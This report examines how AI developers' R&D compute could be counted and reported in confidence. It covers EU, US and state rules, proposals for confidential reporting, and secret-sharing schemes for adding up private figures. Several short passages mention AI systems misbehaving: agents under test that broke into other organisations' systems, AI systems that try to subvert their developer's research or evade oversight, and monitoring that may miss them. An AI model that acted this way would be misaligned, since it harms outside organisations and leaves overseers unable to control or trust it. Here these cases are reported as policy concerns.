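Developers run models for R&D as well as to serve customers, so a reporting scheme can't separate the two uses by distinguishing training from inference. For R&D, developers run models to write synthetic data, to test the models themselves, and to produce the practice answers used in reasoning training. They also run coding assistants for their own researchers.

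Chan and colleagues sort compute by purpose instead. Their proposed breakdown, Metric 12, has seven categories: pre-training, mid-training (a stage between pre-training and post-training), post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment. They focus particularly on internal inference, such as the work of coding and research agents. If compute for internal inference grows faster than compute for serving customers, the company may be automating its research rather than simply growing.

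Generating synthetic data has no category of its own, so one company might count it as internal inference and another as pre-training. Chan and colleagues warn that companies with different ways of working may classify the same activity differently. They suggest that software could label each job submitted to a computing cluster, which would at least keep each company's classifications consistent from year to year. Companies would still need a shared rule for doubtful cases, such as classifying each job by its main purpose when it started.

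### Which period

Suppose a training run lasts from October to March and uses 12 units of compute, half of them before New Year. A developer that counts operations when they happen reports 6 units in each year. One that counts them by the model's release date reports nothing in the first year and 12 units in the second. A developer that switches from the first method to the second between those years counts 6 units twice, and one that switches the other way never reports 6 of the units.

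Denain and Wu had to use the periods that the companies' figures covered: calendar year 2024 for OpenAI, July 2024 to June 2025 for Z.ai, and October 2024 to September 2025 for MiniMax. They compared each company's spending with the models it released in a period starting three months later, because companies pay for development before a launch. This method works for estimating shares, but calculating a total requires figures from the same period for every developer. If compute doubles every year, as in the invented example, moving a developer's reporting year nine months later raises its figure by about two-thirds.

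### Cloud provider or customer

Suppose B also runs a cloud business, and A did 10 of its 40 units of work on B's chips. If A reports everything it used and B adds A's 10 units to its own 30, the total for the five developers comes to 110 instead of 100. If each reports only the work done on its own chips, the total is right, but B appears to have used 40 units and A only 30.

The simplest approach is for the company that decides what the chips run to report the compute used. The cloud provider can report the chip-hours it rented out on a separate line. That line doesn't count toward the total, but an auditor can compare it with the customer's figure.

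The reported figure must include compute from both rented and owned chips. Z.ai's stock-market documents listed its payments to outside computing services but gave no separate figure for R&D on hardware it owned. Its R&D compute was therefore probably higher than the disclosed figure, and the share used for final training runs may have been lower than 12.3%.

### Which operations

A chip's theoretical output is the number of operations it would perform if it ran at peak speed the whole time, while its achieved output is the number it actually performs. At 40% utilisation, A's 40 units of achieved compute would be 100 units of theoretical compute, which equals the achieved compute of all five developers combined. The Commission's formula includes utilisation, so it gives achieved operations.

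Even the number of achieved operations depends on how the developer counts. During training, a chip can save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass through the model raises the count by a third, from six operations per parameter per token to eight, without any additional training. The EU rules let developers exclude the repeated operations, whereas Casper and colleagues want to count every operation the hardware performed.

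Number formats cause a similar problem. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, but the European Commission counts every operation equally regardless of precision. Denain and Wu assume that Nvidia's H800 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and 1.513 × 10^15 at 8-bit. If A moved all its work to the 8-bit format and kept the same utilisation, it could report 61 units instead of 40 for the same chips and hours. A scheme can still count all operations equally if developers also report how much of their compute used each format.

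The Commission lets developers choose any method of estimating compute that they judge accurate to within 30%. For A that means 12 units either way, more than D's entire compute. If all five developers used the full margin in the same direction, the true total could be from 70 to 130 units. If their errors were independent, they would partly cancel, leaving a margin of about 16 units either way. A shared method helps only to a limited extent, because a mistake in the method would affect every figure in the same direction. It helps more with growth rates, since an error that stays the same each year largely cancels out.

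### Seven accounting principles

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for rules that developers can follow in practice but can't easily game:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs of developing a model, including discarded versions and work that fed into it indirectly.
2. Leave out what other people spent on open resources that the developer got for free.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, if it doesn't also make the model more capable.
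4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that crossing either one is enough.
7. Update the thresholds and rules regularly.

They contrast this with guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which recommended leaving out discarded branches and repeated calculations. In the invented example, A would have to count at least 30 units under the principles, because its failed runs and the teacher model both count. Whether the other 10 count depends on how closely A's experiments, evaluations and research assistants relate to the released models. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases like these will remain unclear.

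The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported a direct development cost of less than $6 million for its V3 model. DeepSeek had improved V3 by distilling from R1, a stronger model whose development cost it didn't report. Casper and colleagues would include R1's cost in V3's figure, which better reflects what V3 required. But DeepSeek also released R1, so adding the full costs of both models would count R1 twice. The principle works for judging a single model, but a total should count each piece of work only once, in the accounts of the company that did it.

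**A developer's own open model.** Suppose a developer trains a base model with 20 units, publishes it for anyone to download, and later uses 5 more units to turn it into a much better model. If the first 20 units didn't count, the developer could publish half-finished models to reduce its later figures. Casper and colleagues suggest closing this loophole by counting the compute for any model the same developer released recently, for instance in the six months before development of the new model began. Under this proposal, a developer that waited seven months would still report only 5 units, but under the EU rules it would report 25. Yearly company totals avoid the loophole because the developer reports the 20 units and the 5 units in the years it uses them.

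**Safety training.** Training a model to refuse criminal requests could be exempt under the third principle, but the EU rules require developers to count it because it updates the model's parameters. Training that makes a model both safer and more useful, such as teaching it to follow instructions more carefully, is harder to classify. Casper and colleagues would make the developer justify any exemption in writing. They allow exemptions because counting safety work towards a threshold could discourage it. A statistical total does not create this disincentive, so a scheme can include safety work and list it separately, which would also show how much compute companies use for it.

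**Purchased model outputs.** Suppose developer A pays to use developer B's closed model to generate training data. A knows the bill but not the number of operations, so the fourth principle allows A to estimate that number from the market price of compute. This compute counts as part of A's R&D, but B may also count it as compute used to serve customers. Anyone who adds A's R&D compute to B's customer compute would then count it twice, unless A reports the purchase on a separate line.

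The sixth principle also supports collecting both FLOP and spending. Machine-written data is cheap but uses a lot of compute, whereas data written by people costs a lot and uses almost none. A company can make either figure look small by changing its mix of the two, but making both look small is harder.

The EU has had trouble with the seventh principle. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must adjust the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk when technology makes that necessary. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. Frequent changes, however, make statistics harder to compare over time, so when a scheme changes its definition,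 developers should report at least one year under both versions.

### Levels, shares, growth rates and indices

A developer can report the same activity in several forms, some of which reveal much less than others:

| Form | A's entry | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 40 units | Nothing about size, so it is the most sensitive |
| Share | 20% of R&D compute went on final pre-training | The size of the company |
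| Growth rate | 100% since last year | The starting point |
| Index | 200, where last year is 100 | The starting point |

Only levels of compute can be added across developers to give an industry total. In the invented example, the five developers' growth rates are 100%, 100%, 87.5%, 100% and 150%, which average 107.5%, but the industry grew by 100%, from 50 units to 100. The simple average is too high because it gives E, a very small developer, as much weight as A. Averaging shares causes the same problem. If A uses 20% of its R&D compute for final pre-training and E uses 60%, the average is 40%, but together they use only 11 of their 45 units for it, or 24%.

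Growth rates and indices also protect a company less than they seem to. Anyone who learns A's level for one year, perhaps from an old publication or a leak, can work out its level in every other year. Shares don't have that weakness, but a share can rise for several reasons. Chan and colleagues point out that compute's share of a company's R&D spending could rise because AI is replacing researchers' work, chips became more expensive, or the company wasted computing time.

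Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, described in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, is closer to a share than a statistical index. By this measure, Anthropic's model Claude "leads", under human supervision, less than 1% of the company's AI R&D work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic measured this itself, using its own models as raters. The figure provides information about automation that a compute total can't, but it would be 26% whether the company had used 10 units of compute or 100. It would be more informative if reported with the amount of compute Claude used on internal research, a category in Metric 12.

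A scheme that collects levels can calculate all the other forms from them, but one that collects only shares or growth rates can't recover the total. It therefore makes sense to collect levels in confidence and decide separately what to publish.

### A minimal reporting template

In the template below, the developer reports the widest figure, all R&D compute, and then breaks it down, so an analyst can calculate a narrower figure without asking the developer to choose a definition. The developer also needs to give a reason for any blank, because "zero", "not measured" and "withheld" mean different things, and accepting an empty box for all three would recreate the original problem.

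| Field | Rule | A's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting company | Include subsidiaries; name one reporter for each joint project | A and its subsidiaries |
| Period | Calendar year, by when the operations took place | 1 January to 31 December |
| R&D compute | Achieved operations, whoever owns the chips; all number formats equal; no repeated calculations | 40 units |
| Breakdown | One category for each job, by its main purpose | Final pre-training 8, post-training 6, synthetic data 4, teacher models 7, failed runs 5, experiments 7, evaluation 1, internal assistants 2 |
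| Safety-only work | Already in the total; listed separately | 1 unit |
| Rented chips | Already in the total; name the provider | 10 units, from B |
| Bought-in model outputs | Already in the total; estimate from the price if necessary | 0.5 units, from B |
| Serving customers | Not in the total | 30 units |
| Number formats | Share of R&D operations in each | 75% 16-bit, 25% 8-bit |
| Method and error | State the method and the likely error | Chip records, within 10% |
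| Last year, same rules | Restate if the rules have changed | 20 units |
| Reason for any blank | Zero, not measured, not applicable or withheld | No blanks |

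## Who receives the raw figures: legal duties and proposals for confidential reporting

Developer A has filled in the template, reporting 40 units of R&D compute and how it used them. A's competitors would learn more from this form than from any industry total. Whether A reports truthfully depends on who will read the form and what that reader is allowed to do with it.

### Possible recipients

| Recipient | What it learns | What could go wrong | What it can compel |
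|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Every entry | Competitors read it too | Nothing |
| A regulator | Every entry, with A's name on it | One leak exposes all five forms; the regulator may act against A | Answers and documents, within its legal powers |
| A statistical office | Every entry, with A's name on it | One leak exposes all five forms | Answers, if the law makes the survey mandatory |
| An auditor | A's entries and the records behind them | A leak exposes the auditor's clients; an auditor that A pays may be lenient | Whatever its contract or a law allows |
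| An industry body | Every entry, if its staff collect the forms | Members may learn each other's figures | Whatever the members agreed to |
| Nobody | Only the total | A developer can enter a false figure unnoticed | Nothing |

A has the strongest motive to mislead a regulator, because a regulator has the strongest powers. Suppose the government plans to supervise more closely any developer that uses more than 35 units. A could report 34 units instead of its true 40, which would lower the industry total by 6. The false figure is only 15% below the true one, so a regulator that tolerated errors of 30%, as the European Commission does, would struggle to show that A had done anything wrong.

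A has less reason to understate its figures to a statistical office. In the United States, an agency that collects data under a pledge of statistical confidentiality may use them only for statistics, and an employee who wilfully discloses them can go to prison for up to five years. EU law on official statistics limits the use of data in a similar way. But a statistician who noticed something alarming in A's form couldn't pass it on to the safety regulator, and few statisticians could judge whether A had classified its computing jobs correctly.

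An auditor can check the chip records and pass on only a conclusion, for example that A's 40 units agree with the records to within 10%. If each developer has its own auditor, no single break-in exposes all five sets of records. The auditor's independence is harder to ensure, because a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one.

An industry body could start soonest because it needs no new law. But its members are competitors, and competition law restricts what they may tell each other. The last row of the table describes cryptographic schemes in which the developers' computers jointly calculate the total without sending individual figures to a central office. This removes the risk of a leak from such an office, but also the chance that its staff might notice an implausible entry.

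A scheme could have auditors check each figure at the developer, a statistical office collect the checked figures, and the public receive the total. The regulator would then need a separate power to ask for the figures it uses to enforce the law. Developers would have to believe that the statistical and enforcement channels were separate.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act already gives a regulator access to some compute figures for individual models. The relevant duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning companies that put models capable of a wide range of tasks on the market.

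*Article 52* of the Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission when a model meets the test for high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. The provider must do so within two weeks after the model meets the test or after it becomes known that it will. Developers plan large training runs months ahead, so the Commission may hear of a model before training ends. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the test. The provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission may also designate an unreported model as posing systemic risk.

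The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The list is a very coarse record of compute. In the invented example, A's released models took 18 units under the EU's counting rules. A single model with that much compute would be at 180 times the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the list would show it the same way as a model that had barely crossed it. A listed model may also be below the threshold, since the Commission can designate models on other grounds.

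More detailed figures go into the technical documentation. *Article 53* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a provider to document how it trained and tested its model and what the evaluations found, keep the file up to date, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, on the same site, the file must include the computing resources used for training (for instance in FLOP), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. The documentation duty doesn't apply to open-source models unless they pose systemic risk.

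The AI Office can therefore obtain figures that closed developers no longer publish, but its files would not add up to an industry total. Providers keep the documentation until the Office asks for it. Each file describes one model, regardless of when the computing took place, and omits most experiments and failed runs. If all five invented developers divided their compute as A does, complete documentation of all their models would account for 45 of the 100 units, even after the Office removed overlaps between models.

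Providers can currently choose their own methods of measurement and calculation, and differences between those methods would make the sum even less reliable. Another paragraph of *Article 53* empowers the Commission to set methods so that the documentation is comparable and verifiable. Binding methods would help anyone who later wanted to compile statistics.

The Act doesn't require providers to publish their compute. The main document they must publish is a summary of the content used for training.

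### How the Act protects confidential figures

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, with certain exceptions. Article 53 applies this duty to model documentation.

*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) connects these rules with *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The customer wanted to know how the check worked, but the credit-scoring firm claimed trade secrecy. The court held that a firm making such a claim must show the disputed information to the authority or court handling the case, which then weighs the firm's interest in secrecy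 against the customer's right to an explanation.

Under the same approach to compute, A couldn't withhold a figure from the AI Office simply by calling it a trade secret, but could expect the Office not to publish it. Publishing an industry total would be compatible with that protection only if nobody could use the total to work out one company's figure.

The Office might also need a new legal basis to collect figures for statistics. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission may request documentation and any other information it needs to check whether a provider is meeting its obligations. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models do not require providers to help compile an industry total.

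### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them. During that year the AI Office held technical discussions with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes such discussions as still the Office's preferred first tool. If discussions aren't enough, the Office can demand information or access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, or have the model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

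The Office used its new powers within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mätzler's company represents model providers in the EU, so he has direct knowledge of the process but also clients with an interest in it. Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

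Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 companies had received questions about copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluators should test the models. According to Mondaq, the safety questions covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release.

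In November the Commission wanted more details from OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents, after AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The public accounts of both rounds of questions concern safety, copyright and training data, and don't mention an industry-wide compute figure.

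The AI Office would also need to check what companies tell it. Uuk summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, including those about compute use and evaluation results.

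One of the three groups, Pour Demain, had already found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the group's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The letter and the staffing report are therefore not independent. The Commission's research centre has published a *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which examines how to verify the training runs that developers declare and detect those they don't.

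### How a mandate can produce thin disclosure

The training-content summary is a useful warning for anyone designing a compute report, because published summaries varied in quality despite a legal duty and an official template. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) assessed five of them in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and for the Swiss open model Apertus, which got the highest marks throughout. The summary for Microsoft's Phi failed.

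In March 2026, seven months after the duty took effect, Blankvoort and colleagues could find no summary from any of the leading developers, naming OpenAI, Google and xAI. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about training data in other model documents, but this falls far short of what the template requires.

Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that companies were exploiting the year in which the duty applied but the Commission couldn't enforce it. This is a reasonable guess, though they have no direct evidence of motive. The law also gives providers until August 2027 to comply, but only for models that were on the market before August 2025, so a missing summary for one of those models isn't necessarily a breach. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness in technology, supported the research, but readers can check whether a company has published a summary.

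The four passing grades are weak evidence of how the industry would perform under an enforced rule, because the projects that published were small, open ones that had already chosen openness. The compute record has the same selection problem, since C, D and E report and the two largest developers don't. The grades do show that a small team can complete the paperwork, which weakens any claim by a large company that it lacks the staff.

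Companies that comply with a template can still give thin answers. Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge that the Commission's template has significant shortcomings, and Margoni and King treat under-disclosure as one of its risks. A compute template would have the same problem if it let developers write "more than 10^25 FLOP", which would be true for A but nearly useless. The template needs to require a number with a stated margin of error, and the body collecting it needs the power to return incomplete forms from the day the duty takes effect.

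According to Mondaq, the second set of requests in August 2026 went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined the informal discussions. These companies now have to explain how they are complying, which the Commission couldn't have forced them to do in March, before the enforcement date.

### The American reporting rule that never took effect

The United States nearly created a confidential compute register. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important to national defence. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, proposed a rule that would require companies to report regularly.

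Under the proposal, a company would have notified the Bureau each quarter if it had done either of these things or planned to within six months:

- carry out a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquire or build a computing cluster with very fast internal connections and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100 chips at their 16-bit speed.

The Bureau would then have sent the company questions about its training activities, who held the trained parameters and how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The company would have had 30 days to answer. Under the Defense Production Act, if a company asks for confidential treatment, the government may disclose its information only after deciding that secrecy would be contrary to the interest of national defence.

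Under the rule, the Bureau would have learned who was doing very large jobs, but it couldn't have worked out an industry total from the notices alone. In the invented example, A's final pre-training used 8 units, or 8 × 10^26 FLOP, and would have required a notice if it was a single run. E used 5 units in the whole year. If its largest run used a tenth of that, the run would have been 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the American threshold but five times the European one. E could have done ten such runs without sending a notice, unless its cluster was large enough to require one.

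Quarterly reporting had an advantage over a yearly survey because the Bureau would have asked about the next six months and so learned of a large run before it started. Advance notice is useful for safety, but it makes the reports more sensitive, since a competitor would value a developer's plans more than its history.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before the Bureau finalized the rule. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that neither the order's threshold nor the EU's imposes any duty based on the compute used to run a model. A developer that gets more capability by letting a model work longer on each answer can therefore stay below both thresholds. In Ansari's example, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if it can make repeated attempts or reason for longer.

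### California and New York

State laws now set the main US disclosure duties for frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning, and puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

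These large developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Chan and colleagues highlight the duty to describe how the company manages risks from the internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Large developers also send summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. All frontier developers report serious safety incidents to the same office. California exempts these confidential summaries and reports from its public-records law.

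The Californian law uses compute to determine which developers are covered but doesn't require them to report how much they used. It lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they describe the kind of information removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years, which is better than allowing unexplained blanks.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must also publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the safety incidents it has reviewed. The law contains the basic design of a confidential scheme, in which named companies report to a state office and the public sees combined results, but uses it for incidents instead of compute.

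New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles the Californian law. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Both laws define the models they cover partly by training compute. Neither state asks for a developer's total yearly R&D compute.

### Proposals for confidential reporting

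Sastry and colleagues made an early and detailed case for such reporting in 2024. Besides reports from developers and cloud providers, they considered privacy-preserving monitoring of workloads. A cloud provider would use signs such as the number of chips and how they communicate to work out whether a customer was training a large model, without reading the customer's code or data. They also wanted governments to leave small-scale computing alone, so that ordinary users wouldn't be monitored.

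Their method hides a customer's code and data better than it hides the compute figure. A regulator that enforces a threshold must at least know which developer crossed it. A statistical scheme can hide more because it doesn't have to identify developers to the regulator.

#### Industry-wide aggregates

Chan and colleagues come closest to proposing such a scheme. They recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, potentially as industry-wide aggregates, and name four of their fourteen metrics as candidates: how compute is distributed among activities, compute's share of R&D spending (the "capital share"), the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert its developer's research. They seek an alternative to publication because they rate the first and third as highly sensitive.

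The capital share seems easiest to start with. Companies already track R&D spending for budgets and taxes, and standard tax definitions of R&D would make the figures more comparable. But as with other shares, a simple average of companies' percentages would give small developers too much weight.

To calculate a true industry-wide share, the recipient needs every company's spending in dollars, which is more sensitive than the percentage. A developer might agree to report its share but refuse to disclose the dollar figures behind it. The scheme would have to protect those figures as carefully as it would protect FLOP, or fall back on a simple average of the companies' shares.

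Incident counts have the opposite problem. They are easy to add, but the total depends on how hard each company looks for incidents. If company A installs better monitoring and its count rises from 3 to 30, the industry total may rise even though A's AI systems behave no worse. Chan and colleagues warn that companies may define subversion differently and that AI systems may evade detection. An aggregate would hide which company had improved its monitoring, which readers would need to know to interpret the rise.

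The recommendation does not specify most of the practical details, including which agency would collect the figures, how often, and how many companies an aggregate would have to cover. Chan and colleagues do suggest that outside organisations could collect some of the data under standard protocols.

#### Common formats for monitoring

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) focus on what forecasters need. They think the most relevant early sign of a sudden jump in capability is how much AI systems speed up AI research, and that companies are best placed to track this. They want companies to develop standardised monitoring now, in formats that would allow wider sharing if coordination became necessary. They also want sustained funding for capability evaluations outside the companies, including tests that evaluators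 keep under strict access controls.

One proposal describes reporting as a collective-action problem. A company that shares its automation figures alone may help its competitors, alarm regulators or damage its reputation, even if every company would benefit from knowing how the industry as a whole is doing. The proposal suggests voluntary commitments across the industry or information-sharing agreements arranged by governments. A common format would make the figures easier to combine, but somebody would still have to decide who receives them and what the recipient may publish.

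They argue for assessments more than once a year, because annual ones would come too late to inform decisions if very powerful systems arrive in the late 2020s. They suggest rethinking long timelines if, for example, AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. A confidential aggregate could show that the industry had passed that mark if companies measured automation the same way and reported that often. But more frequent reports would also give outsiders more chances to isolate one company's contribution.

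RAND discloses that the large language models GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus did the primary drafting of the report, while human researchers directed the work, checked facts and revised the text. The developers of those models would be among the companies reporting under its recommendations. The argument about collective action can be judged on its merits, but the report shouldn't count as independent evidence of what human experts believe.

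#### Cloud providers as reporters

Cloud providers could report alongside developers or in their place. Ansari summarises a proposal by Heim and others in which providers would secure systems, keep records and verify information for the government, and enforce rules. Another proposal, by Egan and Heim, would require providers to identify their customers, as banks must under money-laundering laws. The provider would report a customer's identity and chip-hours, which it already needs for billing, and could do so without seeing the customer's code.

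These reports would catch a developer that understated its rented compute, but they would miss chips the developer owns. In the invented example, A did 10 of its 40 units of work on B's chips, so a report from B would cover a quarter of A's compute. B would also be reporting on a direct competitor. B already knows how many chip-hours A bought, so it would learn little from the report, but A would probably prefer an independent body to check the number.

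Ansari adds that the idea is harder to apply to running models than to training them. A training job is large and belongs to an identifiable customer, while a popular model receives a vast number of small requests, many of them from other software. Recording individual requests would also threaten users' privacy. A yearly total of chip-hours avoids this problem, but the provider seldom knows how many of those hours went to R&D.

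#### An international recipient

Companies in one country may refuse to send figures to another country's government. The open letter that Uuk summarises asks the EU to back an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. If such a board collected compute figures, it could receive national totals, with each government collecting forms only from its own companies. The raw forms would then stay in their own countries, but a country with one large developer would in effect disclose that developer's figure, and every government would have to trust the others' totals.

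### Whether any scheme is operating

No independent body appears to be collecting compute figures in confidence from several AI developers and publishing the total. The AI Office can build up files on individual models, and Epoch AI publishes outside estimates for individual companies. Since 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published AI companies' answers to a voluntary questionnaire about risk management, but these answers describe policies and appear under each company's name.

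The semiconductor industry shows that competitors can sustain this kind of reporting. Chipmakers that belong to World Semiconductor Trade Statistics report their sales every month and receive industry totals by product and region, which they can use to work out their market share. A compute total would similarly tell D, with its 10 units, that it accounts for a tenth of the industry's compute, which it can now only guess. R&D compute is harder to define than sales, however, because each sale leaves an invoice.

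## Adding up confidential figures without any party seeing them

The simplest way to calculate an industry total is for every company to send its figure to one organisation, which adds up the figures and publishes the total. For the five invented developers, a statistician could do this in a minute with a spreadsheet. The developers would have to trust that organisation to add correctly, use the figures for nothing else, and keep them from hackers, courts and later governments.

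Whoever collects confidential figures also takes a risk, because they are liable if the data leaks. In the 2010s the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which the city's mayor had set up, wanted to measure pay gaps among local employers. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues (2018) recall in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* that at first no outside organisation would accept the raw salary data.

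Cryptographers have developed ways to calculate the total without any collector seeing the figures. These methods provide input privacy, meaning that nobody else learns a contributor's figure during the calculation. They don't stop anyone from drawing conclusions from the published total.

In one old method, developers pass a disguised running total from one to the next. Developer A picks a random number, say 612, adds its own 40 units of compute and passes 652 to B. B adds 30 and passes on 682, C passes on 697, D 707 and E 712. A then subtracts 612 and announces the total, 100. B can't tell how much of the 652 is A's compute. But if A and C share their figures, they can subtract the 652 B received from the 682 it passed on and learn that B used 30 units. Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application*, add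 that everyone has to take part in sequence and that a single mistake means starting again.

### Splitting each figure into shares

Additive secret sharing avoids both problems. Each developer splits its figure into random-looking pieces, called shares, and sends one to each of several servers run by different organisations. The technique is a basic tool of secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result from private inputs and learn only the result.

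The example uses three servers and arithmetic modulo 1,000, which keeps only the last three digits of every sum. Thus 700 + 500 gives 200, and a result below zero has 1,000 added to it. To split its 40 units, A draws two random numbers between 0 and 999, here 612 and 845. They add up to 457, so the third share has to be 40 − 457, or 583. A sends one share to each server over an encrypted connection, and the other developers do the same:

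| Developer | Figure | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 612 | 845 | 583 |
| B | 30 | 207 | 391 | 432 |
| C | 15 | 958 | 126 | 931 |
| D | 10 | 74 | 703 | 233 |
| E | 5 | 489 | 560 | 956 |
| Sum, last three digits | 100 | 340 | 625 | 135 |

Each server adds up its own column and announces the sum. The three sums add up to 1,100 (340 + 625 + 135), and the last three digits give the true total of 100. The method works because the order of addition doesn't matter, so adding up each column and then adding the results gives the same answer as adding the developers' figures.

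Suppose servers 1 and 2 secretly pool what they received from A. They have 612 and 845, but A's figure also depends on the third share. If A had used 5 units, that share would be 548. If A had used 40, it would be 583. Every figure from 0 to 999 matches exactly one value of the missing share, and every value was equally likely, so the two servers know no more than they did before:

P(A's figure = x | 612, 845) = P(A's figure = x)

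The same is true of any other pair of servers. A faster computer wouldn't help them, because two shares contain no information about the figure. If all three servers collude, they can add 612, 845 and 583 to get 2,040, read off A's 40 units, and do the same for every other developer. A's figure therefore stays secret as long as at least one server refuses to pool its shares.

The modulus has to be larger than any total the figures might reach. If the industry's compute doubled every year, it would reach 1,600 units in four years, and with a modulus of 1,000 the servers would output 600.

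Additive sharing also fails if one server breaks down, because the other two can't recover the total without it. A method published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979 can tolerate the loss of a server. To let any two of three servers recover its figure of 40, A could draw a random step, say 300, and give the servers 340, 640 and 940, which are 40 plus one, two and three steps. A server can't learn anything about the figure from its own number if the arithmetic wraps round at a suitable prime, such as 1,009. Any two servers can work out the step from their numbers, and therefore the 40. This means the total can still be recovered if one server fails, but also that two colluding servers can recover every party's figure.

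### Servers that look and servers that cheat

Cryptographers call a server semi-honest if it follows the rules but analyzes everything it receives. Additive sharing protects the figures against up to two such servers out of three. A malicious server is one that breaks the rules. If server 3 announced 235 instead of 135, the published total would be 200, and nobody would notice, because any number from 0 to 999 is a plausible sum of random shares.

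Stronger protocols attach a tag to each share, calculated with a key that no single server knows. A server that alters a share must also change the tag to match, and without the key it can only guess how. Some protocols offer an intermediate level of protection, called covert security, in which a server that cheats has a substantial chance of being caught.

These checks take extra work, and organisations sometimes decide against them. *Unlocking Cross-Organizational Insights* (Romanini, 2025) describes a system that lets companies jointly analyse advertising data. Romanini's team added a semi-honest mode to software that had offered only covert security, because the new mode ran more efficiently and contracts already bound the parties to follow the rules. In Boston, Lapets and colleagues chose semi-honest security partly because stronger protection would have required them to identify contributors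 or know the full list of them in advance.

Neither reason applies strongly to AI developers. A scheme with five known members already has its list of members, and the reporting template would give the servers only about a hundred numbers to add, so the developers could use the stronger protocol. It wouldn't stop a developer from entering a false figure, though, because the servers would add whatever they received.

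### What else the servers can calculate

Once the shares are in place, the servers can produce other statistics without anyone seeing the inputs:

| Statistic | How the servers get it | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average (20 units) | Divide the published total by five | None |
| Industry-wide share of compute for one purpose | Add up that category and the total separately, then divide | One more sum per category |
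| Number of developers above 35 units (one) | Compare each hidden figure with 35, then add the results | Several rounds of messages between servers |
| Median (15 units) | Sort the hidden figures and reveal the middle one | Many comparisons, so many more messages |

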